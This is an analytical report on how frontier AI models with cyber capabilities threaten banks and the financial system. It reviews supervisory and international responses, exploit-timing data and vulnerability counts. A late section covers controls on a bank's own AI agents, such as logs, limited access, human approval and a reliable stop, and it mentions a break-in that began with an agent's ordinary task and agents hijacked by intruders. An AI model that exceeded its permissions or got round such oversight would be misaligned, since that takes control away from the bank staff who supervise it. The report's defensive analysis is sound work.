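All seven authorities expect some attacks to succeed. Hong Kong's advice on backups is the most specific. The HKMA had earlier recommended that banks keep a third, secure copy of their data, and it now asked banks without one to reconsider. Such a copy could determine whether a bank survives an attack that destroys its main systems and ordinary backups, though it is of little use against a thief who wants to sell customers' records.

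The ECB asks banks to run exercises that combine several disruptions at once, such as a fast attack through a zero-day vulnerability, destructive malware and the loss of a cloud service. A bank that has practised only for the failure of one data centre may find that its plan relies on a supplier that is also down.

### Forty banks with one supplier

The authorities agree that a bank remains responsible for what its suppliers do. Under Japan's measures, which are again the most concrete, a bank should check that its maintenance contracts cover patching and that the supplier will do it at night and on holidays. It should also ask whether the supplier has enough staff to serve many banks at once.

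The last point is difficult to solve by contract. In the payroll case, all forty-one banks could have agreements promising a repair within a day, but if the software company had engineers for only ten, the other thirty-one would still be waiting. The Japanese agency seems to recognise this, because it also asks banks to decide what to repair first and which risks to accept if a supplier falls behind. APRA wants firms to know their suppliers' suppliers, including the AI models built into products they buy. It found that these are often hidden from the firm.

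### Who shares what with whom

Sharing information is the cheapest way to help small banks, which cannot search for flaws on the scale of JPMorganChase. Japan, Hong Kong and Singapore set up new groups to do this, Britain used CMORG, and the ECB pointed banks to their existing networks. In her June speech, APRA's Therese McCarthy Hockey urged firms to share their knowledge of AI, even with competitors (Barnes 2026, *‘Fight fire with fire’*).

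Australia did the most to include smaller firms. In June and July, APRA and ASIC held nine roundtables with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations, including suppliers that the two agencies do not regulate. Some larger firms afterwards arranged workshops for less experienced ones. APRA and ASIC also note that competitors that exchange commercially sensitive information may break competition law, so they should first apply to the competition authority for an exemption. An application takes time, and criminals could exploit a flaw before firms have permission to share information about it, so firms would do better to get permission for a standing arrangement in advance.

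In June, a US executive order established Gold Eagle, a clearing house that coordinates how organisations find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure. The order gives eligible operators, including banks, more access to the government's security tools. It does not require AI developers to get a licence before they release a model. If Gold Eagle works, it could help with the shortage of engineers at shared suppliers, because other organisations would not need to investigate a flaw that one has confirmed.

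The European Commission presented an action plan on cyber security and AI on 6 July. It intends to build its own capacity to evaluate models, including their cyber abilities, in 2027, and to work with the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, to create a secure platform for testing AI in cyber security. Until then, European supervisors will depend largely on tests by others, such as AISI, to judge the threat new models pose to banks.

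## How international bodies explained the danger to the whole financial system, June to August 2026

National supervisors mostly told individual banks and insurers what to do. Over the summer, international bodies dealt with a different problem, which was how attacks on separate firms could turn into a crisis for the whole financial system. They did so mainly in these texts:

- The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole. It can warn authorities but cannot give them orders. The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) is dated 25 June, and the board published it on 7 July. The analysis behind it is in a longer July report, the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026).
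- The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors its member countries' economies and lends to those in difficulty. Its staff note of 30 June is by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, and gives the authors' views rather than the IMF's.
- The July Bulletin, which the BIS published on 20 July, contains most of the economic argument and some new data.
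- Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote a two-page letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors in his role as chair of the FSB, which published it on 31 August.

### From one bank to the others

Most cyber incidents in finance have hurt only one firm. The ESRB points out that the system has relied on this. Attacks rarely succeeded and seldom overlapped, and a coordinated attack on many firms took a great deal of time and money. If AI makes such attacks quick and cheap, several firms are more likely to be in trouble at once.

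Shared software is the most obvious way for one attack to threaten the whole financial system. In the payroll case, criminals who had built one exploit could use it against all forty-one banks, and with AI agents they might do so in a single night. Adrian and colleagues call this a scale effect. They worry less about new kinds of attack than about familiar ones that reach many more targets, much faster. An attack on a shared cloud provider could also affect many banks at once, without anyone breaking into a bank.

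Late salaries would not bring down a financial system, but the danger is greater when other firms need the stopped service to finish their own business that day. Suppose a bank expects 300 million euros from other banks by noon and plans to use it for its own payments that afternoon. If the payment system is down, the money doesn't arrive. The bank then has to borrow or pay late, and paying late passes the problem on to whoever was waiting for its payments. Even sound banks can run short of cash this way. The ESRB is particularly concerned about payment systems and the systems that settle trades, because firms cannot easily replace them.

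Adrian and colleagues cite two failures of this kind, at the euro area's TARGET payment services in February 2025 and at the Bank of England's payment system in 2023. Neither was a cyber attack, but they show that a technical fault can disrupt core markets. Both systems recovered without a financial crisis.

A loss of confidence could spread the disruption, as customers who see three banks go offline may move their money out of a fourth that has no flaw. Destroyed records would be worse than an outage. Martin describes a scenario from Britain's National Risk Register in which attackers overwrite the data of financial infrastructure, repairs take years, and people withdraw their savings because they no longer trust their account balances. The IMF had warned in May that extreme losses from cyber incidents could make it hard for firms to raise money and cast doubt on their solvency, according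 to Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* (2026).

Repairs can also cause simultaneous failures. If many banks rush to install the same patch with less testing, a fault in it could take them all offline at once. The ESRB's example is the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, in which a faulty update to security software disabled computers around the world. No attacker was involved, and estimates of the cost to the 500 largest US companies alone exceed $5 billion.

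The ESRB calls risk "systematic" when attackers hit many institutions independently, and "systemic" once the combined harm impairs the financial system itself. Attacks on dozens of banks need not cause a crisis, because banks hold spare cash, central banks can lend and some payments can be rerouted. Neither the ESRB nor the IMF staff estimate how often these safeguards would work.

### The attacker needs one way in

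In the July Bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues argue that attackers may gain more from AI than defenders, even if both adopt it at the same pace, because an attacker needs only one vulnerable system while a defender has to protect every system all the time.

To illustrate this effect with invented numbers, suppose a bank runs 200 systems, each with an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker could find and use. The chance that at least one system has such a flaw is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If the bank uses AI to halve the risk in every system, that chance falls only to about 63%.

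If defenders can reduce the risk further, to 0.05% per system, the same calculation puts the attacker's chance below 10%. It assumes that flaws are independent and that an attacker only needs to get in, whereas a well-designed network can contain an intruder. The asymmetry therefore gives attackers an advantage but does not guarantee that they win.

Aldasoro and colleagues also explain why AI is well suited to attacks. An attack is a sequence of steps, and after each one the computer under attack returns an error message, a log entry or some other result that a model can read. These results show immediately whether the step worked, which is much harder to tell in, say, business strategy. Defenders get the same quick feedback when they test their own systems. But they may need to spend more on computing as attacks become more frequent, while a single attack is already cheap.

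The other half of the argument is that a firm that pays to find flaws gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a thorough check of the payroll program costs $100,000, and each bank expects it to prevent $20,000 of its own losses. No bank will pay for the check alone, although the forty-one banks together would save $820,000. Economists call the benefit to the other forty an externality. Because of it, firms may look for too few flaws and tell too few others about those they find. Adrian and colleagues agree that firms left to themselves will probably spend less on security than is best for society.

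Aldasoro and colleagues therefore want authorities and firms to coordinate the search for flaws in shared software and to share what they find. This seems right for software that many banks use and no single bank has reason to check. Coordination is less clearly needed where a large software maker already checks its own products. A shared list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to thieves, so whoever keeps it would need very good security.

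The existing market for flaws may be weakening. Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers to report flaws, and the July Bulletin notes that most of these programmes are cutting their payouts. Lower payouts make sense if AI can find flaws cheaply, but they also give researchers more reason to consider selling flaws on the black market.

### What the July Bulletin counted

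Aldasoro and colleagues looked for signs of change in a US government database of published vulnerabilities. Each entry has a severity score of up to 10, and a score of 9 or more counts as critical. The database gained about seven critical vulnerabilities a day in 2018–21, 10 a day in 2022–25, and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026.

The last figure covers only seven weeks, because Aldasoro and colleagues downloaded the data on 18 May. They warn that the counts also reflect a larger software industry and more security researchers. That growth could well explain the slow rise over the years, but it explains the jump in 2026 less well, since neither is likely to have doubled within months. However, a few large software makers clearing a backlog could produce a brief peak.

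Aldasoro and colleagues' explanation for the earlier increase is less convincing. They suggest it may be related to the first widely available AI programming tools, which came out in June 2020 and June 2021. But the higher period starts in 2022, so the dates match only loosely. Such tools could also raise the count either by helping people find flaws or by leading them to write more faulty code.

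The July Bulletin reports a sixfold increase in monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about 5.6 times the 76 it fixed in March and nearly twenty times the 2025 average of 21.5 a month. The increase had started before the announcement, with 25 fixes in January and 61 in February, according to monthly figures reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison.

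AI found 271 of the 423 Firefox bugs fixed in April, and 180 of those 271 were high-severity, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). The other 152 are still twice the March total. AI may have found some of those too, because Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits "other AI models" alongside Anthropic's. Firefox is only one product, and its maker had early access to the model, so other software may not have seen a similar increase. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the pace will last or drop once Mozilla has fixed the old bugs.

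Their statement that a growing share of data breaches is "fully automated" needs more caution. It rests on Verizon data, and the accompanying chart shows a falling share of breaches with a "human element". Verizon generally uses this term for people on the victim's side, such as an employee who falls for a deceptive email, so a breach without a "human element" can still have a human attacker.

The shares of cyber security companies also fell sharply around the announcement. To separate this fall from general market movements, Aldasoro and colleagues measured how far each share departed from its usual relationship with the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies. The fall is surprising at first, since more dangerous attacks should increase demand for protection. Many observers concluded that investors expected AI to make existing security products obsolete. In a footnote, the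 July Bulletin gives a more benign reading, in which banks and other customers buy less protection because the new models help them defend themselves. Sales would fall under either reading, so the share prices cannot show which is right, and they are poor evidence of how safe banks are.

### The case for the defenders

Mozilla considered its results good news. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as writing that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". This view has merit, because criminals can no longer use a repaired flaw against anyone who has updated the browser. Willison also notes that Firefox's existing layers of protection blocked many of the AI system's attempts to exploit the browser.

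The rising counts in the July Bulletin therefore reflect, at least partly, successful defence, and attacks had not risen as much by late September.

Researchers who report a serious flaw often give the software maker up to 90 days to prepare a patch before they publish their findings. But once the patch is released, attackers can use it to find the flaw before every bank has installed it. The ESRB warns that AI can work out from a patch what it fixes, and sometimes produce an exploit before a bank has finished testing the patch. It calls these periods of exposure "unpatchable time windows", during which a bank has to protect itself by other means, such as isolating the vulnerable system.

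Adrian and colleagues write that AI can also help firms spot unusual behaviour, sort alerts and decide what to restore first after an attack. But these uses need good data and systems that work together, which many firms lack. In the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey wrote that the danger to the system will depend partly on how well firms and suppliers cope with a lasting increase in patching, testing and recovery work. This approach is more useful than asking whether AI favours attack or defence in general, because the answer may differ from one bank to another.

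### Small banks, poor countries and Europe

A small bank has fewer systems to protect than a large one, but some of its costs are barely lower. It still needs security software licences, specialists who can use the software and staff to deal with the supervisor. The ESRB expects the extra burden to fall hardest on such firms, and a weak firm can endanger others connected to it.

Adrian and colleagues see a similar divide between countries. Banks in poorer countries use much of the same global software as banks in rich ones, but often have fewer security staff and less access to the best defensive models. They also rely more on small vendors, who may take longer to produce patches. Adrian and colleagues suggest that AI may be less effective against these vendors' custom-built software. But they also warn that AI can find flaws in specialised programs that human attackers struggle to read,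 so banks should not count on this protection.

Europe's dependence on foreign AI developers is a central concern for the ESRB. Nearly all the leading developers are in the United States or China, and the board wants measures that give the EU and its member states timely access to new models. It also warns that giving access to only some countries or types of firm would fragment the EU's financial market.

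The ESRB report cites the US export order of 12 June as proof of the danger and says that Project Glasswing has been "effectively halted". This was already out of date when the board published its warning on 7 July, because the US government had withdrawn the order a week earlier.

An appendix to the report describes three hypothetical cases, in order of severity:

- Criminals use AI against small banks, other financial firms and crypto companies. One bank fails, several crypto firms go bankrupt, and worried customers move their money to larger banks.
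- Foreign intelligence services get into large EU banks and financial authorities and stay there unnoticed. Payments continue as usual, while the intruders pass on secrets that give foreign competitors an advantage.
- A hostile state attacks payment and settlement systems, spreads false information to frighten the public and leaks its AI model so that criminals can join in.

The whole system suffers severe disruption only in the third case. The ESRB does not assign probabilities to the cases, so they are better suited to planning exercises than to judging how worried to be. All three assume that European institutions lack approved access to comparable models. This assumption makes the cases useful for the ESRB's argument about access, but it is pessimistic, because the ESRB acknowledges in the same report that Glasswing had been extended to some EU institutions before the export order.

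### What they wanted governments and firms to do

Much of the advice repeats what national supervisors were already asking of banks. The additions mostly concern things that a bank cannot do alone.

Adrian and colleagues particularly emphasise limiting the damage once an intruder is inside. They say firms should divide their networks so that one stolen password does not open everything, and practise recovery. They also recommend seven actions to authorities, including closer oversight of cloud and AI providers, and coordination with sectors such as energy and telecommunications, on which banks also depend.

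A typical cyber exercise tests whether a bank can restore its systems. Adrian and colleagues' most original proposal is for authorities to simulate the financial consequences too, such as a shortage of cash after two days without payments, or forced sales of assets that push down prices. They also want central banks to plan how to lend in a crisis if their own systems are under attack. For the bank waiting for 300 million euros in the example, such lending could matter more than how soon the software is working again. In a July article, *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian (2026) again called for system-wide exercises that include attacks with AI.

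Bailey's letter extended the discussion from banks to the release of AI models. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that he wrote that many jurisdictions lack protocols for managing how developers build, release and deploy frontier models. He wanted steps towards safe release "on a global basis" (Euronews, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*, 2026). Aldasoro and colleagues had made the narrower suggestion in July that operators of important financial infrastructure could take part in testing models before release. Neither the FSB nor the BIS can require this of an AI developer, but the governments of the finance ministers Bailey was writing to can.

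Bailey stressed the importance of firms being able to rebuild systems and data from "bare metal", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. This means starting with empty machines and reinstalling everything, on the assumption that nothing in the old system can be trusted. The standard is demanding, but a bank that cannot meet it could not respond well to the scenario in Britain's risk register.

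In his letter, Bailey also discussed government debt, high share prices and investors who trade with borrowed money, and warned that a combination of shocks could expose several weaknesses at once. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) highlights his concern about AI companies and large cloud providers investing in each other. Banks depend on some of the same providers for their daily operations, so a fall in AI shares and a cyber attack could put pressure on the same companies.

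### How near and how likely

The four bodies' texts describe much the same danger but differ in how confident they are about it:

| Text | Who gains from AI | How near the danger is |
|---|---|---|
| ESRB, warning and report | Attackers decisively in the short to medium term, defenders probably in the long run | Already here, with defensive benefits arriving gradually over the next few years |
| Adrian and colleagues, IMF note | Possibly attackers, as better defences may not fully make up for better attacks | Growing rapidly, although the course of AI is highly uncertain |
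| Aldasoro and colleagues, July Bulletin | Costs "may favour attackers" | Depends on access to models, computing power and incentives |
| Bailey's letter | No overall verdict | Cyber risk is the "most immediate concern" |

None of them gives a probability of a financial crisis. The ESRB's board came closest to giving a rating when it judged systemic cyber risk to be "severe" in June, up from "elevated" in March (ESRB, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026).

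The ESRB's firmer language does not reflect better evidence. Its report relies heavily on AISI's tests and acknowledges that data on real-world use of the models are limited. It says the models can carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems, which goes beyond what AISI concluded in the spring. The IMF note and the July Bulletin use the same tests, so their agreement with the ESRB is not independent confirmation. The IMF note also misreports CrowdStrike's 65% increase in intruders' speed as a 65% reduction in breakout time, which makes attackers look faster than they were.

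Bailey's phrase about the "most immediate concern" was repeated most widely, and it was probably exaggerated as it spread. The FSB's press release (2026) used it in a paragraph about frontier AI, after a separate paragraph on debt markets and share prices, so the more natural reading is that cyber attacks are the most immediate of the dangers from AI. Reuters, in *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026), took it to mean that cyber risk from AI ranked above every other danger to the financial system. Even on the narrower reading, Bailey was giving the subject new prominence, since his previous two letters to the G20 had concentrated on other risks, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*.

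The ESRB's caution about the next few years seems reasonable even on this limited evidence, because banks need time to replace old systems and attackers can strike before they finish. Its confidence that attackers have a "decisive" advantage is harder to justify, because repairs rose more than attacks did over the summer. The board has committed to reassessing the danger every quarter.

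## The paper's argument and how well its evidence supports it

Crisanto and colleagues wrote after most of these summer texts had appeared, and they cite all four bodies. Their own argument has five steps:

1. Frontier models have sharply cut the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its use in an attack.
2. Break-ins at banks and insurers are therefore more likely.
3. Firms share software makers, cloud companies and AI developers, so trouble at one provider can spread to many firms and countries.
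4. Financial authorities are converging on the same response.
5. That response, which is to apply existing rules faster, is broadly enough, with a few additions for AI agents.

If banks still had weeks to make repairs, they would have good reason to map their suppliers but much less reason to hurry.

### Where "weeks to minutes" comes from

Crisanto and colleagues write that the window "has narrowed from weeks to minutes" and cite a staff paper by the Institute of International Finance (IIF) in a footnote. However, they take only an argument for faster patching from that paper, not a measured time.

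The source cited in the next footnote is closer to the FSI paper's wording. It is a web page about Project QuiltWorks, a coalition of security firms, consultancies and insurers that CrowdStrike leads, and the paper cites it for a different claim. On that page CrowdStrike writes that the window "has collapsed from weeks to minutes", and the rest of the sentence matches the FSI paper's word for word. CrowdStrike gives no measurement for this, and further down the page it refers to "exploits measured in hours". It had been more careful on 20 April, when it wrote in *Frontier AI Is Collapsing the Exploit Window. Here’s How Defenders Must Respond* (2026) that the window was shrinking and approached real time only "in some cases".

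The phrase therefore probably comes from the marketing of a company that sells help with the problem. In their conclusion, Crisanto and colleagues write more cautiously that the period "may be measured in hours". In a few hours, a bank could wake the person in charge and switch off the payroll program, but in a few minutes it would have to rely on an automatic defence.

### Days before a break-in, minutes after it

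Published measurements of how soon attackers use a flaw are in days. Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, estimates in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that the mean was minus seven days in 2025. The figure is negative because attackers often used a flaw before the vendor had released a patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

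A mean like this can mislead. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch comes out, and four others 3, 5, 7 and 10 days after theirs. The mean is minus seven days, but a bank that patched within two days would have fixed four of the five flaws in time.

The median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025, and the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5, according to the security company Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*. The attacks must have started earlier, since CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has noticed an attack. Rapid7 summarizes the change as weeks becoming days and, in some cases, minutes, which is better supported than the FSI paper's version.

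Both measurements predate Claude Mythos Preview, so they cannot rule out that exploiting flaws within minutes became common in 2026. Mythos Preview had a two-hour limit for each exploit in ExploitGym, so those results suggest that some flaws can be exploited within hours.

Much shorter times do exist, but they measure something else:

| Interval | Starts with | Ends with | Figure for 2025 | Source |
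|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to exploit | Release of the patch | First known attack | Mean of minus 7 days | Kutscher |
| Time to listing | Publication of the flaw | Entry on CISA's list | Median of 5 days | Rapid7 |
| Hand-off | An intruder's first access | A second criminal group takes over | Median of 22 seconds | Kutscher |
| Breakout time | An intruder's first access | Movement to other systems | Average of 29 minutes | Crisanto and colleagues |

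The hand-off from the group that breaks in to its partner took more than eight hours in 2022. It now takes seconds, mainly because the first group installs its partner's tools during the initial infection, which doesn't require AI.

Breakout time starts once an intruder is inside, so a bank cannot lengthen its remediation window by responding to intruders faster, or the other way round. Patching the payroll program on the first day does not stop somebody who logs in with a stolen password and reaches other systems 29 minutes later. The bank needs monitoring and internal barriers for that. Crisanto and colleagues define breakout time correctly, but they call both periods a "window" within a few pages, so a hurried reader could easily confuse the two.

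CrowdStrike may stop publishing its breakout time figure. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, told the company's 2026 conference that "breakout time is over" and that the next annual report would need a different measure, according to CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026). Supervisors would then lose one of their few annual series on how fast intruders move.

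### Thirty years of flaws in six months

The FSI paper also repeats CrowdStrike's forecast that six months will bring more vulnerabilities than the last 30 years. Daniel Bernard, the company's chief business officer, made the forecast in a May speech to sales partners, according to CRN's *Patching Is ‘Just Phase One’ Of AI’s Disruption To Cybersecurity* (2026). He said recent announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI "suggest" it, and CRN's account includes no calculation.

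A day earlier, at the same event, CrowdStrike's president, Mike Sentonas, had complained of "so much misinformation" that people thought they had only hours to prepare. CRN's *CrowdStrike President* (2026) reports that Sentonas expected a surge to about 200 new vulnerabilities a day within 6 to 18 months. Six months at that rate would produce about 36,000 new vulnerabilities.

The forecast can now be compared with the CVE catalogue, the public register that gives each known vulnerability a number. The security company Cynet (2026) reports that the catalogue held more than 300,000 entries at the end of 2025. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries between the start of 2026 and 13 November. Even if all of these had appeared in the six months after Bernard's speech, they would equal only a third of the earlier total.

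Bernard spoke of discovery, and people who find flaws keep many of them private until a patch is ready. VulnCheck attributes only 442 of the year's published entries to Anthropic, which had reported more than 10,000 serious flaws by May. The unpublished backlog could be large, but outsiders cannot count it, so the forecast is hardly usable as evidence.

The more cautious forecasts were also wrong. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) described an updated forecast of about 66,000 entries for the year, but the catalogue passed that number well before November. Sentonas's forecast of 200 a day was also too low. Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026) reports that Google counted 10,740 disclosures in August, or nearly 350 a day, up from 5,045 in January.

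The rise included dangerous flaws as well as trivial ones. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 CVEs of high or critical severity from notable organisations in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Crisanto and colleagues were right that discovery had sped up greatly, but they could have supported the claim with counts like these instead of a salesman's forecast.

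### Whether break-ins became likelier

The FSI paper's evidence for an increase in break-ins is weaker. It rests largely on Verizon's finding that software flaws had overtaken stolen passwords as a way to break in. That finding predates the new models, so it cannot show their effect.

In Mandiant's investigations, exploits were the most common way into systems for the sixth year running, at 32% of intrusions in 2025. Financial firms accounted for 14.6% of the investigations. Kutscher says Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". Most breaches still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

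Better evidence appeared three weeks after the FSI paper. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. Greig reports that attackers had exploited 141 newly disclosed vulnerabilities by the end of August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the year's total would be about 212, two thirds more than in 2025. Google's researchers attribute the increase to the quick exploitation of selected high-risk flaws rather than to a surge in zero-days, and they think attackers may be using AI to work out from a patch which flaw it fixes.

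VulnCheck's figures support the same conclusion. According to Cornelißen, attackers use a stable share of published flaws, about 1.4%. The number of published flaws has doubled, so the number attackers use has roughly doubled too. But 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is 1,400, about ten times Google's count, so the two companies clearly define exploitation differently. Neither figure measures the number of breaches, since criminals might use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

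Crisanto and colleagues also report the view of experts who see less of a change. These experts argue that an attacker still has to choose targets, keep access and avoid detection. They think AI mainly saves time and effort with existing methods, while weak authentication and unpatched known flaws remain the leading causes of breaches. The FSI paper relies on newspapers and the trade press for both sides of this debate, and its citations do not always fit its claims well. It cites a Reuters article for the view that the models are powerful accelerators, although the article's headline calls fears of unfettered hacking "overstated".

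The sceptics' point is strong, but it contradicts the FSI paper less than it seems to. If criminals mostly use known flaws, a tool that turns those flaws into exploits faster would help them. Weak authentication, the other cause the sceptics cite, deserves more attention than it gets in discussions of patching, because no patch stops an intruder who has a valid password.

A shorter window also raises the danger more for some banks than for others. An organisation that takes 43 days to patch, the median Verizon reports, was already too late when exploits took five days, and is little worse off if they take five minutes. A bank that patches in three days used to be safe from many of these attacks and no longer is. The shorter window therefore mostly hurts well-run banks, while slow ones suffer more from the growing number of flaws and of people able to exploit them. Crisanto and colleagues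 do not make this distinction, but it affects what a supervisor should ask of each kind of bank.

### Whether trouble spreads through shared providers

The danger from shared providers is the best established part of the argument and depends least on AI, as the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 showed. Kutscher describes thieves who break into online software companies, steal the keys kept there and use them to enter customers' systems. In a letter to the G20 quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, Andrew Bailey also singled out "highly concentrated third-party service providers".

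But Crisanto and colleagues give no numbers for this danger. They do not show how many banks depend on each provider, or how long those banks could manage without it. They also group together events that affect banks differently. A flaw in the payroll program exposes all forty-one banks to attack, while an outage at the supplier only stops them from using the service. A government order that cuts off an AI model is different from both. In the one real case, the US order of June took two models away for 19 days without any reported disruption to banking. That is evidence that access can vanish, but not yet that the damage "can cascade across firms and jurisdictions".

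That could change as banks give more work to such models. A bank can go two weeks without a model that drafts summaries, but if it loses one that sorts its security alerts, it might not notice an intruder.

### Similar statements, different requirements

Crisanto and colleagues observe "a notable degree of convergence" among authorities. The authorities do converge in the subjects they cover, since nearly all mention boards, patching, recovery and suppliers. This is unsurprising, because they had the same international standards and British tests to work from.

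It is much less clear that the supervisors' statements require the same things. None of the most detailed texts sets a time limit for patching, so two supervisors can both ask for prompt patching while one accepts ten days and the other thirty. An international bank comparing the statements would find a shared list of topics, but it could not tell from them whether one patching schedule would satisfy every supervisor.

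The choice of jurisdictions also makes agreement more likely. The FSI paper's table lists responses to Mythos Preview, so an authority that saw no need to respond could not appear in it. South Africa is the only one of the 11 jurisdictions that is not rich. The table omits China, where developers make the leading open-weight models. It also omits India and South Korea, although organisations in both countries had joined Project Glasswing in June.

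These omissions limit the paper's advice as well as its survey, because banks in poorer countries have the extra difficulties that the IMF staff note described. Supervisors there may have few inspectors and no Glasswing member to learn from. An example from a similar country would probably have been most useful to the supervisors with the least money.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

The main argument for keeping the rules is that the old precautions still work. New York's financial regulator took the same view in May, writing that "the best preparation for Frontier AI Models is a robust cybersecurity program", as quoted by Deloitte. The FSI paper's best evidence is the Mexican case, where ordinary measures could have dealt with many of the flaws. The paper does not compare banks that followed the standards with banks that did not.

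Even a bank that works fast cannot patch in time if attackers use a flaw before its patch exists, as Mandiant's negative average implies they often do. It has to limit what an intruder can reach. FS-ISAC, the financial industry's body for sharing information on cyber threats, emphasizes this in *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), which recommends planning prevention and containment in advance so that barriers hold back an attack before the response team has assembled. Existing standards allow for such planning, but "faster" does not describe it well.

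Some firms also cannot go much faster. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that rely heavily on old software, have few security staff and struggle to follow best practice. Telling such a firm to do the same things sooner will not help unless it gets more staff or replaces its systems. The FSI paper's own table includes a similar warning from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which reviewed several firms and found that the discovery of flaws was accelerating faster than firms could respond.

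Crisanto and colleagues acknowledge "remaining gaps for frontier AI" and want supervisors to invest in expertise. Their position is reasonable as a starting point, since a new rulebook would take years and the existing one is far from fully applied. It has looked somewhat weaker since December, when OpenAI's newer models got through AISI's hardened network, although nobody was defending the network.

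### What the paper advises

Most of the advice is about removing delays. The FSI paper presents it largely as a description of what authorities already ask for, but the conclusion makes clear that its authors agree:

- **Boards.** Directors should know enough about AI to judge the danger, include it in the limits they set on risk and settle who may decide what. The aim is to shorten the time between the first warning and an order to act.
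- **Patching.** Periodic checks and fixed monthly repair dates are no longer enough, so firms should look for flaws and repair them continuously. They should also check every user and machine on each request, an approach called zero trust, instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network.
- **Recovery.** Since some attacks will succeed, firms should rehearse realistic ones, keep critical services running during them and make sure that suppliers can still help when many customers call at once.
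- **Suppliers.** Firms should map their critical dependencies, test together with the most important providers and secure a contractual right to information. They also need an exit plan they could really carry out, with another provider, data in a form that can be moved, or staff who can do the work by hand.
- **Sharing.** Firms, supervisors, cyber agencies and technology companies should pass on what they know quickly, including across borders.

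The paper mentions tolerance of planned downtime only in its footnote on the IIF. This is a pity, because continuous patching means taking services offline more often, and banks will hesitate to do that if they expect their supervisor to object.

Crisanto and colleagues say firms should consider how AI fits into their defences, for instance to find flaws, spot unusual activity or speed up an investigation, but they do not recommend requiring its use. Firms should not expect AI to make up for neglected basics, since finding 500 flaws in a week is of little use to a bank that can repair only 20.

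The advice also has to be proportionate, so a small, simple firm need not do as much as a large one. Crisanto and colleagues want a sound minimum for everybody and stricter requirements for firms that rely more on frontier AI. Tying requirements to AI use suits the risks from a bank's own AI systems better than the risk of attack, because a small bank that uses no AI still has the payroll program, and the exploit works just as well there.

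### Controls on a bank's own agents

The additions for AI agents come partly from the FSB's June 2026 consultation report on the responsible adoption of AI, which Crisanto and colleagues summarise in their annex. The report was a draft for comment, so here the argument that existing rules suffice relies on practices that were not yet final.

The Hugging Face break-in, which began with an ordinary task, shows why agents need separate treatment. Crisanto and colleagues conclude from it that a bank should assess the whole system, including its tools and permissions, not only the model.

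Suppose the bank with the payroll program uses an agent to install patches. The controls would work roughly as follows:

- An **inventory** lists the agent, its purpose and the person responsible for it, so that staff know it exists.
- An **activity log** records each step, tool and system it uses along the way, as well as the final result. If payroll fails on Friday, staff can see what the agent changed on Thursday.
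- **Limited access** means that the agent has its own identity and only the permissions it needs. It can reach the payroll server but not the payment system or the open internet.
- **Human approval** is necessary before high-impact actions, such as a change to the live service.
- A **reliable stop** lets staff halt the agent or take over the work. They also need a way to undo a half-finished change, since stopping an agent in the middle of an installation can leave the program broken.

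The FSB's draft also recommends that boards limit agents' autonomy and rule out some uses entirely. Firms should test agents under controlled conditions and have specialists attack them, both before and after deployment. If an outside developer reveals little about its model, the firm should test the model more or restrict it further.

The IIF, which represents many of the firms concerned, called the draft's account of AI's benefits and risks fair and balanced. Its *Response to Consultation* welcomed the recognition that not adopting AI can also be risky, and suggested that the final version explicitly mention defensive uses.

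The FSI paper does not discuss the conflict between human approval and the demand for speed. If an exploit might arrive within hours, an agent that finishes its work at 2 a.m. should not wait for a manager to arrive at nine. Banks could approve some actions in advance, such as isolating a single machine, and keep a person on call for the rest. But each advance approval gives more power to an agent that has misunderstood its task, or to an intruder who has taken control of it.

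### Patch now or test first

Continuous patching conflicts with careful testing in much the same way. Deloitte, a consultancy that advises firms on such problems, expects the number of patches organisations need to rise from tens to thousands and overwhelm their usual test cycles and staged releases.

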